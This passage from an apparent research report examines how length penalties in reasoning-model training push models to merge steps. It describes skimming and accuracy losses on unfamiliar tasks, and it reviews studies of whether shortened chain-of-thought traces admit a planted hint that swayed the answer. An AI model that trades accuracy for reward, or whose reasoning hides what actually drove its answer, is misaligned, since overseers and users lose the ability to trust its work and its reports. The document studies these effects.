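Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each token carries a penalty of 0.0005, and merging two steps saves 20 tokens. On an easy problem, where the rest of the trace is right 95% of the time, merging raises the expected reward if it adds less than about 1.05 percentage points to the risk of an error in that step. On a hard problem, where the rest is right only 20% of the time, the limit is 5 points. Merging can therefore add the most risk and still raise the expected reward on the problems where the model is already most likely to fail.

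When saving tokens raises the reward only for correct answers, F cancels out, because a model that is rarely right rarely benefits from the tokens it saves. With a 500-token trace and steps that were originally right 98% of the time, the limit is about 1.3 points on both problems, which is much stricter for the hard problem but slightly looser for the easy one.

GRPO can favour merging steps even when merging lowers the average reward. Suppose a model always solves a problem with small steps, and merging two of them adds a 1% chance of failure. In a group of eight rollouts with the merged step, all eight are right 92% of the time. Their rewards then differ only through the length penalty, and GRPO's normalization cancels the size of that penalty. Most updates therefore only favour shorter traces, although the rare failures count heavily when they occur. Leave-one-out scores don't cancel the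 penalty's size, so they follow the break-even rule more closely.

All of this assumes that the model saves tokens by merging steps. If it can save as many by cutting repetition, it gets the same reward without losing accuracy. Penalties aimed at text that contributes little, as in SwAP, should therefore put less pressure on the model to merge steps while it still has such text to cut.

### Mistakes that training does not reveal

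The accuracy in the break-even rule is accuracy on the training problems, so a step that is safe on those problems can be too large for others. Suppose a model trains on sums of two-digit numbers and learns to add three of them at once with almost no errors. The same step often fails with five-digit numbers, but training never penalized those failures. The model may still add five-digit numbers three at a time, because training has made that step size its default.

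Qwen3-4B, the model in the spelling test, was trained with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers, and its results in competition mathematics stayed stable. None of the training problems required it to inspect thousands of words one at a time, so skimming had never reduced its reward. Limiting the penalty to correct answers protects accuracy only on tasks like those in training.

Larger numbers also did more harm in the Llama experiment. After 50 steps, the model had lost 14% of its correct answers on MultiArith, 34% on GSM8K and 47% on GSM-Hard. GSM-Hard was the least like the model's training data, but it was also the hardest test, so unfamiliarity is only one possible reason for the larger loss.

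Developers could look for such failures by testing a penalized model on tasks with more operations, longer numbers or more items than its training problems had. If accuracy drops, asking the model to write every intermediate result would help show whether its steps were too large or it did too little checking or search. The spelling test suggests this can work, at least when the model has kept the ability to take smaller steps.

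### Whether shorter traces still give the reason for an answer

A trace can also become less useful to a reader if it leaves out what led the model to its answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the model switches to that option, they call the trace faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

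Arora and Zanette found that length penalties made traces less faithful, but the later study of Qwen3-4B and two other models found the opposite. The main difference was how they defined faithfulness. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", while the later study had a language model judge whether the trace described the answer as depending on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but includes a promise to reason independently counts as faithful only under the first definition. Faithfulness rose even in Arora and Zanette's own models when measured by the stricter definition.

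Shorter traces were often more faithful to begin with, but this explained only part of the increase in faithfulness. For the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers controlled for length, and they found no convincing explanation for it. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the results considerably, and all of the models were small.
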